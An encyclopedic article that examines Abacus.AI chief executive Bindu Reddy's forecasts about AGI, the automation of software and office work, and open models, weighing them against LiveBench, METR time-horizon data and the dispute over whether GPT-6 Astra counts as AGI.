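# Bindu Reddy's forecasts of AGI and AI progress

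## Who Bindu Reddy is and how her forecasts can be checked

Bindu Reddy is the co-founder and chief executive of Abacus.AI, a San Francisco company that sells access to AI models and to software built on them. She frequently comments on X (formerly Twitter) about how fast AI is improving, when it will take over office work and programming, and how near artificial general intelligence (AGI) is. AGI here means AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. Researchers have no agreed test for AGI, which makes it hard to check a forecast that gives a date for it.

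Her background is more in products than in research. According to *Bindu Reddy*, a short biography from TWIML AI, she was head of product for Google Apps, which included Docs, Spreadsheets, Slides, Sites and Blogger. She then co-founded and ran Post Intelligence, a deep-learning company for social media influencers, which Uber bought in 2017. At Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing arm, she was general manager for "AI verticals". Her organisation launched Amazon Personalize and Amazon Forecast, which let businesses train deep-learning models on their own data without a large team of specialists.

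She started her present company in March 2019 with Arvind Sundararajan, who had also co-founded Post Intelligence, and Siddartha Naidu, a co-creator of Google's BigQuery database service. It was first called Reality Engines. In 2020, VentureBeat reported that the company had been renamed Abacus.AI, had raised $13 million in a funding round and had 22 employees. Its business then was making predictions from companies' tabular data. In *5 Q's for Bindu Reddy, Co-founder and CEO of Abacus.AI*, an interview by Omaar for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, Reddy gave fraud detection, video recommendations and customer churn as typical uses. She said at the time that if AI were a person, it might be "a toddler at best".

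The company's products have since changed almost completely. Its ChatLLM subscription costs $10 a month and gives access to more than 100 models. Some are closed models, such as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which people can use only through the maker's service. Others are open-weight models (Reddy usually says "open source"), whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Abacus.AI also adapts open-weight models, most recently in the three-model Smaug line, which it announced on 10 September 2026 in *Abacus.AI Launches the Smaug Line of Open-Weight Models* (2026).

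Abacus.AI also sells agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with software tools and little supervision. Its main agent, DeepAgent, breaks a request into steps, carries them out through services such as Gmail, Slack and Salesforce, reviews the result and tries again if necessary. It switches between models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Abacus.AI itself.

Reddy therefore has a commercial interest in much of what she predicts. Abacus.AI sells rapid automation of office work, done by models that a customer can swap for one another. This is a reason to look for evidence from people who have nothing to sell, but it does not make her forecasts false. Someone who installs agents in companies for a living may well notice what the agents can do before an outsider does.

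Reddy had 192,376 followers and 17,589 posts on X, according to a page from the X analytics service SuperX stored on 1 May 2026, though the count may be somewhat older. Her most-viewed posts on X have little to do with forecasting. One from October 2024, complaining about the hostility Elon Musk was getting for his politics, had about 51 million views, and a joke from March 2025 about AI cat videos had about 25 million.

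### LiveBench

Part of Reddy's standing as a commentator comes from LiveBench, a public test of language models that Abacus.AI sponsors. The test is meant to deal with contamination, which is when a model scores better than it should because it was trained on the test questions. This happens because test questions usually end up on the internet, and new models train on much of the internet. *LiveBench* (White, Dooley and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of coding contests, where models do far worse on problems that appeared after their training data ends than on earlier ones.

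Eighteen people wrote that paper. Eight, including Naidu, were at Abacus.AI, and the others were at New York University, Nvidia, the University of Maryland, the University of Southern California and Columbia. Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of deep learning, is a co-author. Reddy is not a co-author, but she heads the company that pays for LiveBench and employs many of the people who built it. Promotional articles that say she "runs" LiveBench are accurate only in that sense.

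After its first updates, the test had 1,000 questions in 18 tasks across six categories: mathematics, coding, reasoning, language, instruction following and data analysis. In one task, the model puts the shuffled plot summary of a recent film back in order. In another, it corrects the spelling in a recent research abstract without changing anything else. A program can check the answer to every question, so scoring needs no human or AI judge. White and colleagues wanted to avoid both because people favour certain writing styles, while AI judges tend to favour long answers and their own, and make mistakes on hard questions.

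LiveBench scores each answer from 0 to 1, averages those scores within each task, averages the task scores within each category, and then averages the category scores to get an overall score. OpenAI's o1-preview had the highest overall score of the 40 models in the paper, 64.7, which is the average of its scores in coding (50.8), data analysis (64.0), instruction following (74.6), language (68.7), mathematics (62.9) and reasoning (67.4). Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 16 points higher in coding but six points lower overall. A model described as "the best" on LiveBench may therefore have the highest overall score without being the best at the work a particular reader cares about.

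White and colleagues planned to replace about a sixth of the questions every month, starting with the oldest and easiest, so that the whole test would be replaced in about six months. They also keep each new batch private for a month. Even so, they weakened their claim from "Contamination-Free" in the title of the project's code page, LiveBench (2024), to "Contamination-Limited" in the title of the later version of the paper.

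LiveBench no longer seems to be updated every month. *Position* (2026), a paper about the evidence behind claims of record results, describes monthly updates. But *AI Benchmark Report* (2026), a summary of leaderboards from 16 June, still cited a LiveBench release of 8 January. In *Introducing the Smaug Line*, Abacus.AI presented its September models using a release dated 25 June 2026. That release has seven categories, including a new one for agentic coding, and the overall score is now the mean of the seven category averages. Longer gaps between releases give public questions more time to enter training data, so LiveBench probably protects against this less well than originally planned.

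Because LiveBench's questions became harder, the average score of the models that stayed on the leaderboard fell by about 1.2% over the first two updates. The order of the models hardly changed (the rank correlation between successive versions was above 0.997). For checking forecasts, LiveBench is therefore good for comparing two models on the same release, a strength that Epoch AI's *LiveBench* also identifies. It is poor for measuring how far AI has come since 2024, because a score of 65 then and a score of 65 now are based on different questions.

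Abacus.AI also competes in the test it sponsors. Dracarys 2, a model it fine-tuned, came fourteenth in the 2024 paper, and the current leaderboard lists one of its Smaug models under a filter for fine-tuned models. Automatic scoring leaves little room for favouritism, and outsiders can repeat the test using the code and older questions, which are public. UK Government BEIS's *LiveBench* is a version of the test in a British government collection of AI evaluations. The newest questions stay private at first, so outsiders have to trust the organisers' results on those.

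This work gives Reddy an early and detailed view of new models. The LiveBench team invites developers to submit their models for testing, and a company that resells more than 100 models has to try each one soon after its release. If she writes that a new model is better at code than the one before it, she may have results that most of her readers have not seen. This helps much less with longer-range predictions, because results from existing models are only indirect evidence about what offices will look like in 2028.

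### Where her statements come from

Most of the record consists of posts on X, and often the only accessible copy is a capture on another site. A capture that keeps a post's full text and timestamp, as SuperX's do, is strong evidence of what Reddy wrote and when. But SuperX lists her most-liked posts first, so its list is heavy on jokes and politics and could easily omit a serious prediction that drew little attention. A post's absence therefore doesn't show that she never made a forecast or that she deleted one.

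In February 2026 the data science site KDnuggets published *Bindu Reddy*, a long article about her labelled "Sponsored Content". Its many direct quotations make it useful for finding out what she thinks, but they are undated. One begins "Three years ago, they refused to release GPT 3.0". GPT-3 came out in 2020, so she most likely wrote that in about 2023, not 2026. The paraphrases may be less reliable than the quotations. In a direct quotation Reddy expects AI to create whole software systems "soon", but the article's own prose says "within months". She may have used both phrases on different occasions. If not, the writer shortened her timeline.

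The fullest statement of her forecasts in her own words is an interview by Tom White, which the news site GeekWire published in *In Conversation*. (White has no apparent connection with the LiveBench paper's first author.) According to a disclaimer at the end, GeekWire's newsroom had no part in it. White's questions are friendly, and he doesn't press her on a date. The interview is still a better source for what she predicted than the KDnuggets article, because it gives her answers at length, with the questions. Some answers contain a rocket emoji, which suggests that she, or someone working for her, typed them. The copy used here is undated, but the models she discusses place the interview in early 2026.

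The models she discusses place it in early 2026.

Abacus.AI's profile of Reddy is advertising. It is a reliable source for what the company sells and how the company wants people to see her, including the slogan "AGI control center", which she also uses in her X biography. It is weak evidence of what she forecast, because it retells older predictions after the fact and in the company's words.

### What makes a forecast checkable

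Nobody can mark a forecast right or wrong unless it has three parts: a claim about the world, a due date by which the claim must come true, and a resolution criterion, which is the observable fact that settles whether it did.

Many of Reddy's remarks lack at least one of these. When Omaar asked her about deepfakes and disinformation, she said she was hopeful her company's tools would help, and that more advanced AI would "one day" probably be able to judge how likely a piece of content was to misinform. Because she gave no date, she can still say that the day has not come if such tools never appear. The remark therefore helps describe her outlook but can't be counted as a hit or a miss.

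In May 2024, Reddy wrote that Apple and OpenAI had just closed a deal and that "the new Siri will be from OpenAI". The claim sounds definite but is hard to score. The following month, Apple announced that Siri would be able to pass some requests to OpenAI's ChatGPT, while Siri itself stayed Apple's. Reddy was right if her claim is read loosely to mean that OpenAI's technology is available through Siri, but wrong if it is read literally to mean that OpenAI makes Siri. The fair approach is to set the criterion from her wording before looking at the outcome, and to give both results where the wording allows two readings.

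"In six months" runs from the day Reddy said it, so an undated quotation is of little use. Even a year can be ambiguous. In introducing the GeekWire interview, White gives the date for AI handling most white-collar work as "by 2028", but Reddy's own answer is "between 2026 and 2028". The forecast should be judged by her wording, which gives her until the end of 2028.

Forecasts that include probabilities can be graded more finely than right or wrong. One measure is the Brier score, (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Scores are averaged over many forecasts, and lower is better. If the event does not happen, a forecast of 90% scores 0.81 and a forecast of 60% scores 0.36. Reddy puts no percentages on her forecasts in the GeekWire interview. At most she calls something "likely", so those forecasts can be marked only as right,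 wrong, still open or too vague to judge, and a cautious guess counts the same as a confident one.

The last difficulty is selection. Among more than 17,000 posts there are bound to be some striking hits as well as misses, and admirers and critics will remember the ones that support their view. Calculating Reddy's hit rate would require every dated forecast she has made, including the dull ones. The surviving captures and promotional articles are not a complete record, so they are much more useful for judging particular forecasts than for estimating how often she is right.

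## What she has said about when AGI will arrive

Reddy gives no date of her own for AGI in the statements examined, but she has repeated other people's estimates without choosing among them. She has given dates for the automation of office work, and she uses the term AGI in her company's slogan.

### Her statements in date order

In November 2021, Reddy wrote on X that the human brain, unlike a neural network, can learn from just a few examples, according to SuperX's capture of the post. She was mainly making a point about people, and went on to blame stereotyping on conclusions drawn from too few experiences. But learning quickly from little experience is a large part of what researchers mean by general intelligence, so the post at least shows that in 2021 she thought neural networks lagged behind humans in this ability.

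In a post on 25 December 2024 defending skilled immigration to the United States, she wrote that without the immigrants' skills "there will be NO utopia, AGI, and AI-building-AI." She gave no date for AGI. In September 2025 she wrote that a $100,000 annual fee on H-1B visas, which American employers use to hire skilled foreigners, would cause the country to lose its technological lead. If AGI depends on those immigrants, the fee should delay it, but she did not mention AGI in that post.

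"AI-building-AI" means AI systems that design and train their successors. Abacus.AI's agents improve differently. According to KDnuggets, they have a persistent memory that they can search and update from one session to the next. Such an agent may get better at its job because it has noted which fix worked last week, while the model underneath stays the same. An AI that improved its own design would change the model itself, and the better model could then do the next round of research. This feedback, which saved notes don't create, is why some people expect progress to speed up sharply once AI can do AI research.

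The KDnuggets article of February 2026 gives a range of other people's estimates. In GeekWire's *Bindu Reddy, CEO of Abacus.AI*, an interview with Tom White from about the same time, Reddy names years for the automation of white-collar and blue-collar work but never mentions AGI. By 12 April 2026 her X profile described Abacus.AI's product as "your AGI control center". Taken literally, the phrase implies that AGI already exists, which contradicts the KDnuggets article, so it is more sensibly read as a slogan.

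Reddy never estimates in these statements when AGI will arrive, but she does describe changing her mind about AI's dangers. In the interview, she told White that she was "initially sympathetic" to concerns about AI safety but lost that sympathy when the predicted disasters did not happen, even though far more powerful models had become freely available.

### Why the February 2026 range is not a forecast

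Reddy comes closest to giving a timetable in a quotation in the KDnuggets article. She says credible researchers agree that nobody has yet achieved AGI, and that estimates of when it will arrive range from less than 18 months to decades.

Well-known people did hold views at both ends. Gizmodo pointed out that Elon Musk, who predicted AGI by 2026, had predicted it by 2025 a year earlier. The AI researcher Andrew Ng said in February 2026 that AGI was still decades away, according to PYMNTS's *AI Pioneer Andrew Ng Expects Decades-Long Wait For AGI*. They may disagree partly because they define AGI differently. Ng's definition requires AI that can perform any intellectual task a person can, such as learning to drive. Someone who requires only that AI do most desk work will expect AGI sooner, even if they agree with Ng about the pace of research.

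Reddy's range is a fair summary of opinion, but it is empty as a forecast because almost nothing that could happen would contradict it. The short estimates would be right if a company built undisputed AGI in March 2027, and the long ones would be right if nobody had built it by 2045. Even the near end of the range, counted from the article's publication, is not until August 2027. If nobody has built AGI by then, the people who gave the short estimates will have been wrong, but that won't contradict Reddy's range.

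Reddy could have turned the range into a forecast by saying how likely each part of it was. For example, a 30% chance of AGI by the end of August 2027 would get a Brier score of 0.09 if AGI had not arrived by then and 0.49 if it had, and readers could compare her with someone who said 5% or 80%. Musk's prediction for 2025 is easier to score than anything in Reddy's range. He was wrong if she was right that nobody had achieved AGI by February 2026.

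She also predicts in the KDnuggets article that "models empowering builders have the best chance of achieving AGI first." "Builders" presumably means programmers and others who make software. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all offer models for coding, so the prediction fits whichever of them gets there first, and "best chance" also allows for someone else to do so.

### What she means by AGI

In its marketing, Abacus.AI attributes to Reddy an unusual idea of AGI, in which intelligence is spread through a company's software. Many agents share an understanding of the company's data and procedures, and employees work through a single layer that coordinates them. Most people who use the term instead picture one very capable system from a research lab.

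In that arrangement, no single model would have to match a person across most intellectual tasks. AGI would arrive gradually, so a company could be a tenth or half of the way there, which makes AGI even harder to date. This may turn out to be a realistic account of how AI spreads through offices, but it also defines AGI as something conveniently close to what Abacus.AI sells.

Reddy also measures AI against people rather than perfection. In the KDnuggets article, she calls it annoying when people insist that language models be 100% correct, since humans make mistakes and write bugs too. She says that once someone has automated and tested a task with an AI model, the model "VASTLY outperforms any human". Comparing AI with people is reasonable, but her claim about tested tasks, even if true, is limited evidence about AGI. A company can only test work in advance if it can describe that work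 in advance, and general intelligence is largely the ability to handle work that nobody anticipated.

She is most concrete about what AI needs in the same article, where she lists the abilities required to automate white-collar work. Agents must have infinite memory, manage thousands of tools, learn continually from new data and experience, and carry out tasks that last days or weeks. They must also learn new fields as they work and handle text, images, audio and code. A system that could do all of this well would come close to AGI, though she doesn't offer the list as a definition.

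Researchers could test several of these abilities much as she describes them. They could connect an agent to 5,000 tools and count how often it chooses and operates the right one. To test continual learning, they could give it a job, correct its mistakes, and see whether it repeats them on a similar job a month later. Tests of learning on the fly and of work with images and audio already exist.

Memory and task length need more careful wording. No finite test can show that a memory is infinite; a tester can only check whether the agent still finds a planted fact after, say, a thousand more sessions. The KDnuggets article describes Abacus.AI's existing agents as having "persistent, infinite memory", so the phrase probably means only that they can keep adding notes.

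A task can last days or weeks without being difficult, such as checking an inbox once an hour for three weeks. A more demanding measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model succeeds at in 50% of attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

The list is also hard to reconcile with Reddy's remark to White that "the technology is ready" and that the open question is how fast organisations can adapt. If automating office work still required continual learning and week-long tasks, the technology was ready only if agents could already do both in early 2026. She may have meant that it was ready enough for companies to start. That would be a much weaker claim, and the date of full automation would then depend on further research as well as on how quickly companies change.

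### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

Seven months after the KDnuggets article, two prominent AI executives said that AGI was here. OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Greg Brockman, the company's president, said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* quotes him calling AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". OpenAI did not officially call Astra AGI, according to Android Authority's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

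Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, was blunter, posting on 6 September that "AGI has arrived." Within hours Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the industry's claims, objected that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Marcus called the post an attempted "takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. His objection holds whatever Astra can do, because without a stated definition nobody can check the claim, and the companies that profit from AGI get to decide when it has arrived. The same objection applies to a product sold as an "AGI control center". ACS, Australia's professional body for computing, reported that other experts questioned Brockman's claim too.

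Forrester, a research and advisory firm, nevertheless agreed with the executives on the main point. In August 2025 it had defined AGI as software that pursues goals across domains by learning new skills, collaborating and building its own tools, and predicted a first, "competent" stage between 2026 and 2030. It judged that Astra had narrowly reached that stage. Astra wrote its own software libraries while solving unfamiliar games, but at the end of each run it lost what it had learned, and Forrester called collaboration "the thin leg".

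Forrester wrote down its criteria in advance, unlike Huang, and attached years to them, unlike Reddy. But its first stage requires only that a system work effectively within a specific domain under close supervision, which is a low bar for general intelligence.

Forrester also accused Marcus of moving the goalposts. It argued that he had helped develop one definition of AGI and then turned to a list of ten tasks, several of which looked more like tests of superintelligence. Marcus and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage had proposed that list earlier, counting success on at least eight of the tasks as strong evidence of generality, so they did not invent it to exclude Astra. Still, readers may reach different verdicts depending on which definition they hold Marcus to.

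The AGI Society, which has its own research conference and journal, made the most systematic comparison. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI*, which it published on 10 September 2026, compared Astra's results with the tests that researchers have proposed over the decades. It found no direct results for Astra on some of these tests. For Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for human in conversation, the evidence came from earlier GPT models.

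Astra's scores were also uneven. OpenAI reported 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics test, but 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of automating workflows. The last two are closer to the office work Reddy talks about. But a score of 41.4% does not by itself show that Astra is below human level, since people might also fail many of those tasks.

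The AGI Society also warned about combining the achievements of different systems. OpenAI had just disclosed a result on the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI said that a more capable internal model had generated the proof and that Astra had then formalised and verified it. The result is evidence of what OpenAI can build, but it doesn't show that Astra could have found the proof itself.

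### ARC-AGI-3

Much of the case for Astra rested on ARC-AGI-3, a test made by the nonprofit ARC Prize. An AI system enters an unfamiliar, game-like environment without written instructions and has to explore, work out the goal and how the environment behaves, and plan its actions. The test is designed to measure how efficiently a system learns new skills, which is close to the ability Reddy described as a weakness in 2021. Before Astra, leading models scored around 1%, according to Forrester.

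Astra scored 62.7% on ARC Prize's standard setup, which is the same for every company's models, and 99.9% with an adapter that preserves the model's reasoning between requests. OpenAI used the higher figure in its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. The standard score is better for comparing models from different companies, while the adapted score is better for estimating what Astra can do with software that suits it, which is how a business would want to use it. ARC Prize also found that Astra needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of the levels.

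ARC Prize cautions that even a perfect score would not prove that a system is AGI. The environments are small and have definite goals, whereas much office work involves finding out what a client or manager wants. It is also hard to see why Astra in particular should mark the arrival of AGI, since on the day of its release the testing firm Artificial Analysis scored it 61 on a broad index of model ability, five points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 (Willison, 2026).

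All of Reddy's statements above predate Astra, so they don't settle whether she would agree with Huang, but her list of required abilities gives a partial answer. Astra showed one of them by learning new games on the fly. Forrester found that the learning disappeared after each run, which suggests that Astra still lacked continual learning, another ability on the list. An agent platform can partly make up for this by saving notes between sessions, and Reddy's idea of AGI includes the platform as well as the model.

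## Her dates for the automation of software engineering and office work

Reddy gives dates for the automation of work much more readily than for the arrival of AGI. Between December 2024 and early 2026 she made at least nine predictions about agents in companies, programmers, office jobs and the software business. Four of these nine had some kind of due date. She never said how to judge whether any of them had come true, so the last column below gives one reasonable reading of her words.

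| When | Forecast | Due date | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Organisations will have 50 to 500 agents | End of 2025 | A survey in which the typical organisation runs at least 50 |
| 30 May 2025 | College will become obsolete | None | A lasting collapse in enrolment or in graduates' extra pay |
| 30 May 2025 | Blue-collar work will pay more than white-collar work | None | Official figures for median pay |
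| 30 May 2025 | There will be 100 times more software than people need | None | Nothing measurable |
| 30 May 2025 | Subscription software will lose value | None | Software companies' shares fall behind the wider market |
| 4 February 2026 | Agents will build, run and repair whole software systems | "Within months" | An agent keeps a real product running for months without human repairs |
| Early 2026 | AI will automate most white-collar work | End of 2028 | AI does over half the hours of office work that people did in 2025 |
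| Early 2026 | Robots will handle blue-collar work | End of 2030 | The same measure for manual work |
| Early 2026 | Teams of 10 to 20 will run multi-billion-dollar operations | None | A company with 20 staff has over $2 billion in annual revenue |

Only the forecast about the number of agents has clearly reached its deadline. An unsigned profile of Reddy on YesPress dates it to December 2024, when she also called 2025 "The Year of AI Agents". The profile also quotes a January 2025 version of the forecast that ends "That's Q3", which would move the deadline to September. It gives no exact date for either post, so the end of 2025 is the safer deadline to assume.

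SuperX's captures of her popular posts include no earlier prediction about replacing programmers. The closest is a post from 2 October 2024, in which she wrote that it "would be great for humanity if AI replaced doctors ASAP", which is a wish rather than a forecast.

Her May 2025 post made related predictions about abundant software and about SaaS (software as a service, rented by subscription). If AI makes software cheap enough for companies to write their own, there will be more of it and less reason to rent. By February 2026 she was telling companies to cancel all their SaaS subscriptions and buy an agent platform, which Abacus.AI sells. Investors could test the SaaS prediction by tracking a fund of software shares such as iShares Expanded Tech-Software, which rose 29% in 2024, according to IT Brew (2025).

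Programmers could keep their jobs even if the amount of software grew a hundredfold. The number of programmers a country employs is roughly the amount of software people pay for, divided by the amount each programmer produces. If both grow a hundredfold, employment stays the same. Jobs disappear if output per programmer grows faster than paid demand, and Reddy implies that it will when she says there will be more software than anyone needs.

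The claim about whole software systems comes from the KDnuggets article, which Abacus.AI's *Press* page dates to 4 February 2026. The tasks it lists are designing, testing, monitoring and scaling systems, adding features, fixing bugs "without human intervention" and handling technical support. "Within months" is the article's phrase, while Reddy's own word is "soon". If the phrase means within six months, the deadline passed in August 2026, but if it means within a year, the deadline is February 2027. Because the claim is about what agents will be able to do, one convincing demonstration would be enough to confirm it.

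The creator of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, made a bolder forecast than Reddy that month, saying that the job title of software engineer could be gone by the end of 2026, according to Munis (2026) in *‘It’s going to be painful for a lot of people’*.

The remaining forecasts come from Reddy's interview with White. When he asked how far away the teams of 10 to 20 were, she answered "Closer than people think!" and then gave her dates for white-collar and blue-collar work. Revenue is a better test of the forecast about small teams than valuation, because investors can value a start-up with 15 employees and hardly any customers at several billion dollars.

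Reddy predicts that manual workers will out-earn office workers. If robots are doing blue-collar work by 2030, as she also predicts, manual workers will have only a few years to do so before their own jobs are at risk.

### Tasks, adoption and jobs

When Reddy says that AI will "automate" work, she could mean that AI can do a task, that companies use it for the task, or that people lose their jobs to it. An insurer might have an agent that can read claims but still send every claim to a person, because its database is old or its lawyers are worried about the risk. Or it might let the agent read every claim and keep its staff to handle the disputed ones.

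In March 2025, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it within 12 months (Fore, 2025, *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming*). Arvind Krishna, the head of IBM, expected 20–30%.

Some months later, AI was writing over 30% of new code at Google and, by Amodei's account, 90% at Anthropic, according to *CEO of most popular AI coding tool warns*. Krishna's forecast was much closer for Google. Amodei was right about his own company, but his six-month forecast covered all code, and Google's figure alone makes it look badly wrong.

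His 12-month forecast was more accurate. Fortune (2026) reported that by February 2026, developers at leading technology companies had largely stopped writing code line by line, and Spotify's co-chief executive said that its best developers had not written any code since December. The report covered only leading companies, and their developers still had jobs directing the AI systems that wrote the code. Amodei had expected programmers to keep setting goals and conditions for a while, though he thought AI would eventually take over that work too.

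Amodei's forecast had a percentage and a deadline, so readers could see where it failed. Reddy's "within months" had neither.

### What agents can do so far

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has the best-known measurements of AI's time horizon (the task length at which a model succeeds half the time). It gives models a large set of tasks that skilled people have also attempted, and measures each task's length by how long those people took.

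Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported on 20 November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the time horizon on METR's largely software-based tasks is doubling about every 3.6 months. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and they usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation.

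If that trend continued to the end of 2028, the horizon would double about seven more times, to roughly 3,500 hours, or more than a year and a half of full-time work. Nobody knows whether the trend will last that long, but it makes Reddy's date for white-collar work less outlandish than it sounds, at least for work that resembles METR's tasks.

Much office work differs from METR's tasks, which are self-contained and well specified, because real jobs draw on earlier conversations and unwritten knowledge. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* therefore suggests thinking of a two-hour task as one that takes two hours for a new hire or a freelancer, rather than for someone who knows the project. A 50% success rate is also low for a business. An accounts department that needs 99 correct results out of 100 would have to give the same agent much shorter tasks.

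METR's November update also included work that depends on judgement. Models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One likely reason is that developers improve models through reinforcement learning, which rewards models for success and works best when a program can check the answer. METR still found that models were getting better at hard-to-score tasks.

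METR's results on judgement count against Reddy's statement to White in early 2026 that "the technology is ready", if she meant ready to do most white-collar work. But designing evaluations and weighing arguments are probably harder to automate than processing invoices, so the results don't rule out rapid automation of routine office work.

Her forecast about software systems fits the evidence better. Agents can now design, write and test substantial programs. But METR's tasks don't show an agent keeping a product with real users running for months and repairing it without help, so that part of her forecast remains unproven.

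### Whether AI only has to beat fallible people

Reddy's argument that AI need only beat fallible people also appears in her 2024 post about doctors, who she said "frequently make mistakes".

The argument is good when someone can count the errors. A company can give an agent and its own staff the same 1,000 invoices, compare both sets of results with the correct totals, and use whichever did better. When errors are hard to detect, nobody knows whether the agent or the staff has the lower error rate.

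The errors that matter most are also the ones reviewers miss. Suppose a lawyer makes four mistakes in 100 contracts and colleagues catch three, while an agent makes two that read so smoothly that nobody catches them. The agent makes half as many mistakes, but twice as many go uncaught. People also tend to make different mistakes, whereas a model that misinterprets a standard clause may do so in every contract a company signs.

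Errors in software can also go unnoticed. In *Cursor CEO warns vibe coding builds ‘shaky foundations’*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reports that Michael Truell, chief executive of the coding-tool company Cursor, warned against letting AI build software without anyone looking at the code. Each new layer rests on code that nobody has checked, he said, and eventually "things start to crumble". This warning suits Truell's business because he sells a tool for programmers who stay involved. Reddy also has a business that benefits from her confidence.

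Companies could have agents do the checking, and Abacus.AI's DeepAgent already reviews its own results. But a model that gets the meaning of a clause wrong when it drafts a contract may make the same mistake when it checks the draft.

None of this proves that people do better. Nobody has a reliable count of the bad strategy memos that humans write, and an agent might already write fewer. But Reddy's claim applies to a task "once you automate and test" it, and a company has no good way to test this sort of work.

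### How many agents companies use

Other forecasters expected companies to adopt agents more slowly than Reddy did. Deloitte, a consulting firm, predicted that a quarter of companies using generative AI would start agent pilots in 2025, rising to half in 2027, according to IT Brew. Logan Kilpatrick, who heads Google AI Studio, said that about 12 months usually pass between an AI capability becoming possible and its widespread adoption. That put meaningful use of agents closer to 2026, The Decoder reported.

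The software company Salesforce reported that more than 18,500 organisations had begun using its agents by late 2025. If "the year of AI agents" means the year in which many companies started using them, Reddy was right. The figure can't be used to check her forecast of 50 to 500 agents per organisation, because a company with one agent counts the same as one with 300. Since so many companies were only just starting, the typical organisation almost certainly had fewer than 50.

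Her forecast would be easier to meet under a loose definition of "agent", since a firm whose 60 employees each had a scheduled AI summary of their email could claim 60 agents. But Abacus.AI now says in its own marketing that this vision is only beginning to take shape in 2026 and 2027.

If companies take Kilpatrick's 12 months to adopt what AI can do, agents must be capable of most office work by the end of 2027 for her 2028 date to hold. Reddy told White that the open question is how fast organisations can adapt, so she could be wrong if companies adapt slowly, even if the technology arrives on time.

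### Whether people lose their jobs

Reddy gives no figure for job losses. Her forecast for white-collar work could come true even if most employees kept their jobs and supervised agents. But if 20 people can run a company that now needs thousands, the job cuts would be enormous and should eventually appear in employment data.

Reddy cited Amazon's cuts in middle management to White as an early sign, but companies cut managers for many reasons, and she offered no evidence that agents had taken over their work. Technology companies were also making large cuts before agents could do much. Intel and Tesla, for example, each cut over 10,000 employees in the two years before March 2025, Fore reported, and METR's time horizon for AI agents was still only about an hour at the end of that period.

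Layoffs may also be the wrong thing to count, because a company can shrink by not hiring. Total employment in an occupation is a better test. According to Fore, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics predicted that employment in software development would grow 17% between 2023 and 2033. That forecast predates the recent gains in AI coding, but it gives readers a figure for checking predictions of replacement later.

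Krishna argued that a company whose programmers become more productive gains market share and can then offer more products. Paid demand for its software would grow along with each programmer's output, so it could keep its staff. But one company's gain in market share can be another's loss, so the argument doesn't show that programmers as a whole would keep their jobs.

### Her warning about programmers' skills

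In April 2026, two months after the "within months" claim, Reddy wrote that she was meeting job candidates who seemed to have lost touch with the basics of coding. She asked who would fix critical problems if AI systems failed, according to *Are coders forgetting how to code?* (2026), a news article that paraphrases her post. This worry is hard to reconcile with her earlier claim, because the candidates' loss of skill should not have mattered much if agents would fix bugs without human intervention within months.

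Her small teams offer one way to reconcile the two. A company that replaces 200 programmers with ten supervisors needs those ten to be very good, because each is responsible for far more code. Most programmers would lose their jobs, and the rest would need deeper knowledge than before. But people usually become experts by doing junior work first, so companies that stop hiring beginners may later struggle to recruit supervisors.

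Reddy also says in the KDnuggets article that the best programmers have "a very good command of the English language" and can write detailed specifications of exactly what a program should do. This fairly describes the developers at Spotify and elsewhere who direct AI instead of typing code. It fits less well with replacing programmers altogether, because someone still has to decide what the software should do. She adds that small changes to a prompt can have a huge effect on the result, which is a reason to keep a careful person in charge. The YesPress profile quotes her, without a date, as saying that AI "isn't about replacing humans".

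But writing specifications and repairing code are different skills, and someone who only writes specifications may never learn to find the fault in a failing database. Employers disagree about which skill to test. *Anthropic hiring manager says he stopped giving coding interviews* (Cawley, 2026) reports that he stopped because Claude is better at them, while Reddy evidently still expects candidates to know the basics. The same manager was advising junior engineers in October 2026 that "hunger beats tenure", so Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, still had software engineers with two months left in the year.

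## Her forecasts of model progress and of open models catching up

Reddy's most testable forecast is that open models would "likely" match Claude Opus 4.5's performance at the time of the interview within six months. She made it while speaking to White in GeekWire, after naming Opus 4.5, a closed model from Anthropic, as her first choice for difficult reasoning. The target is fixed, so better closed models released later don't affect whether the forecast is correct.

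Reddy probably gave the interview between 27 January and 5 February 2026. She calls Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot released on 27 January, arguably the best open model available. She also says that Opus 4.5 is her choice "right now", which suggests that she answered before Anthropic released Opus 4.6 on 5 February. Her six-month forecast would therefore come due between 27 July and 5 August 2026.

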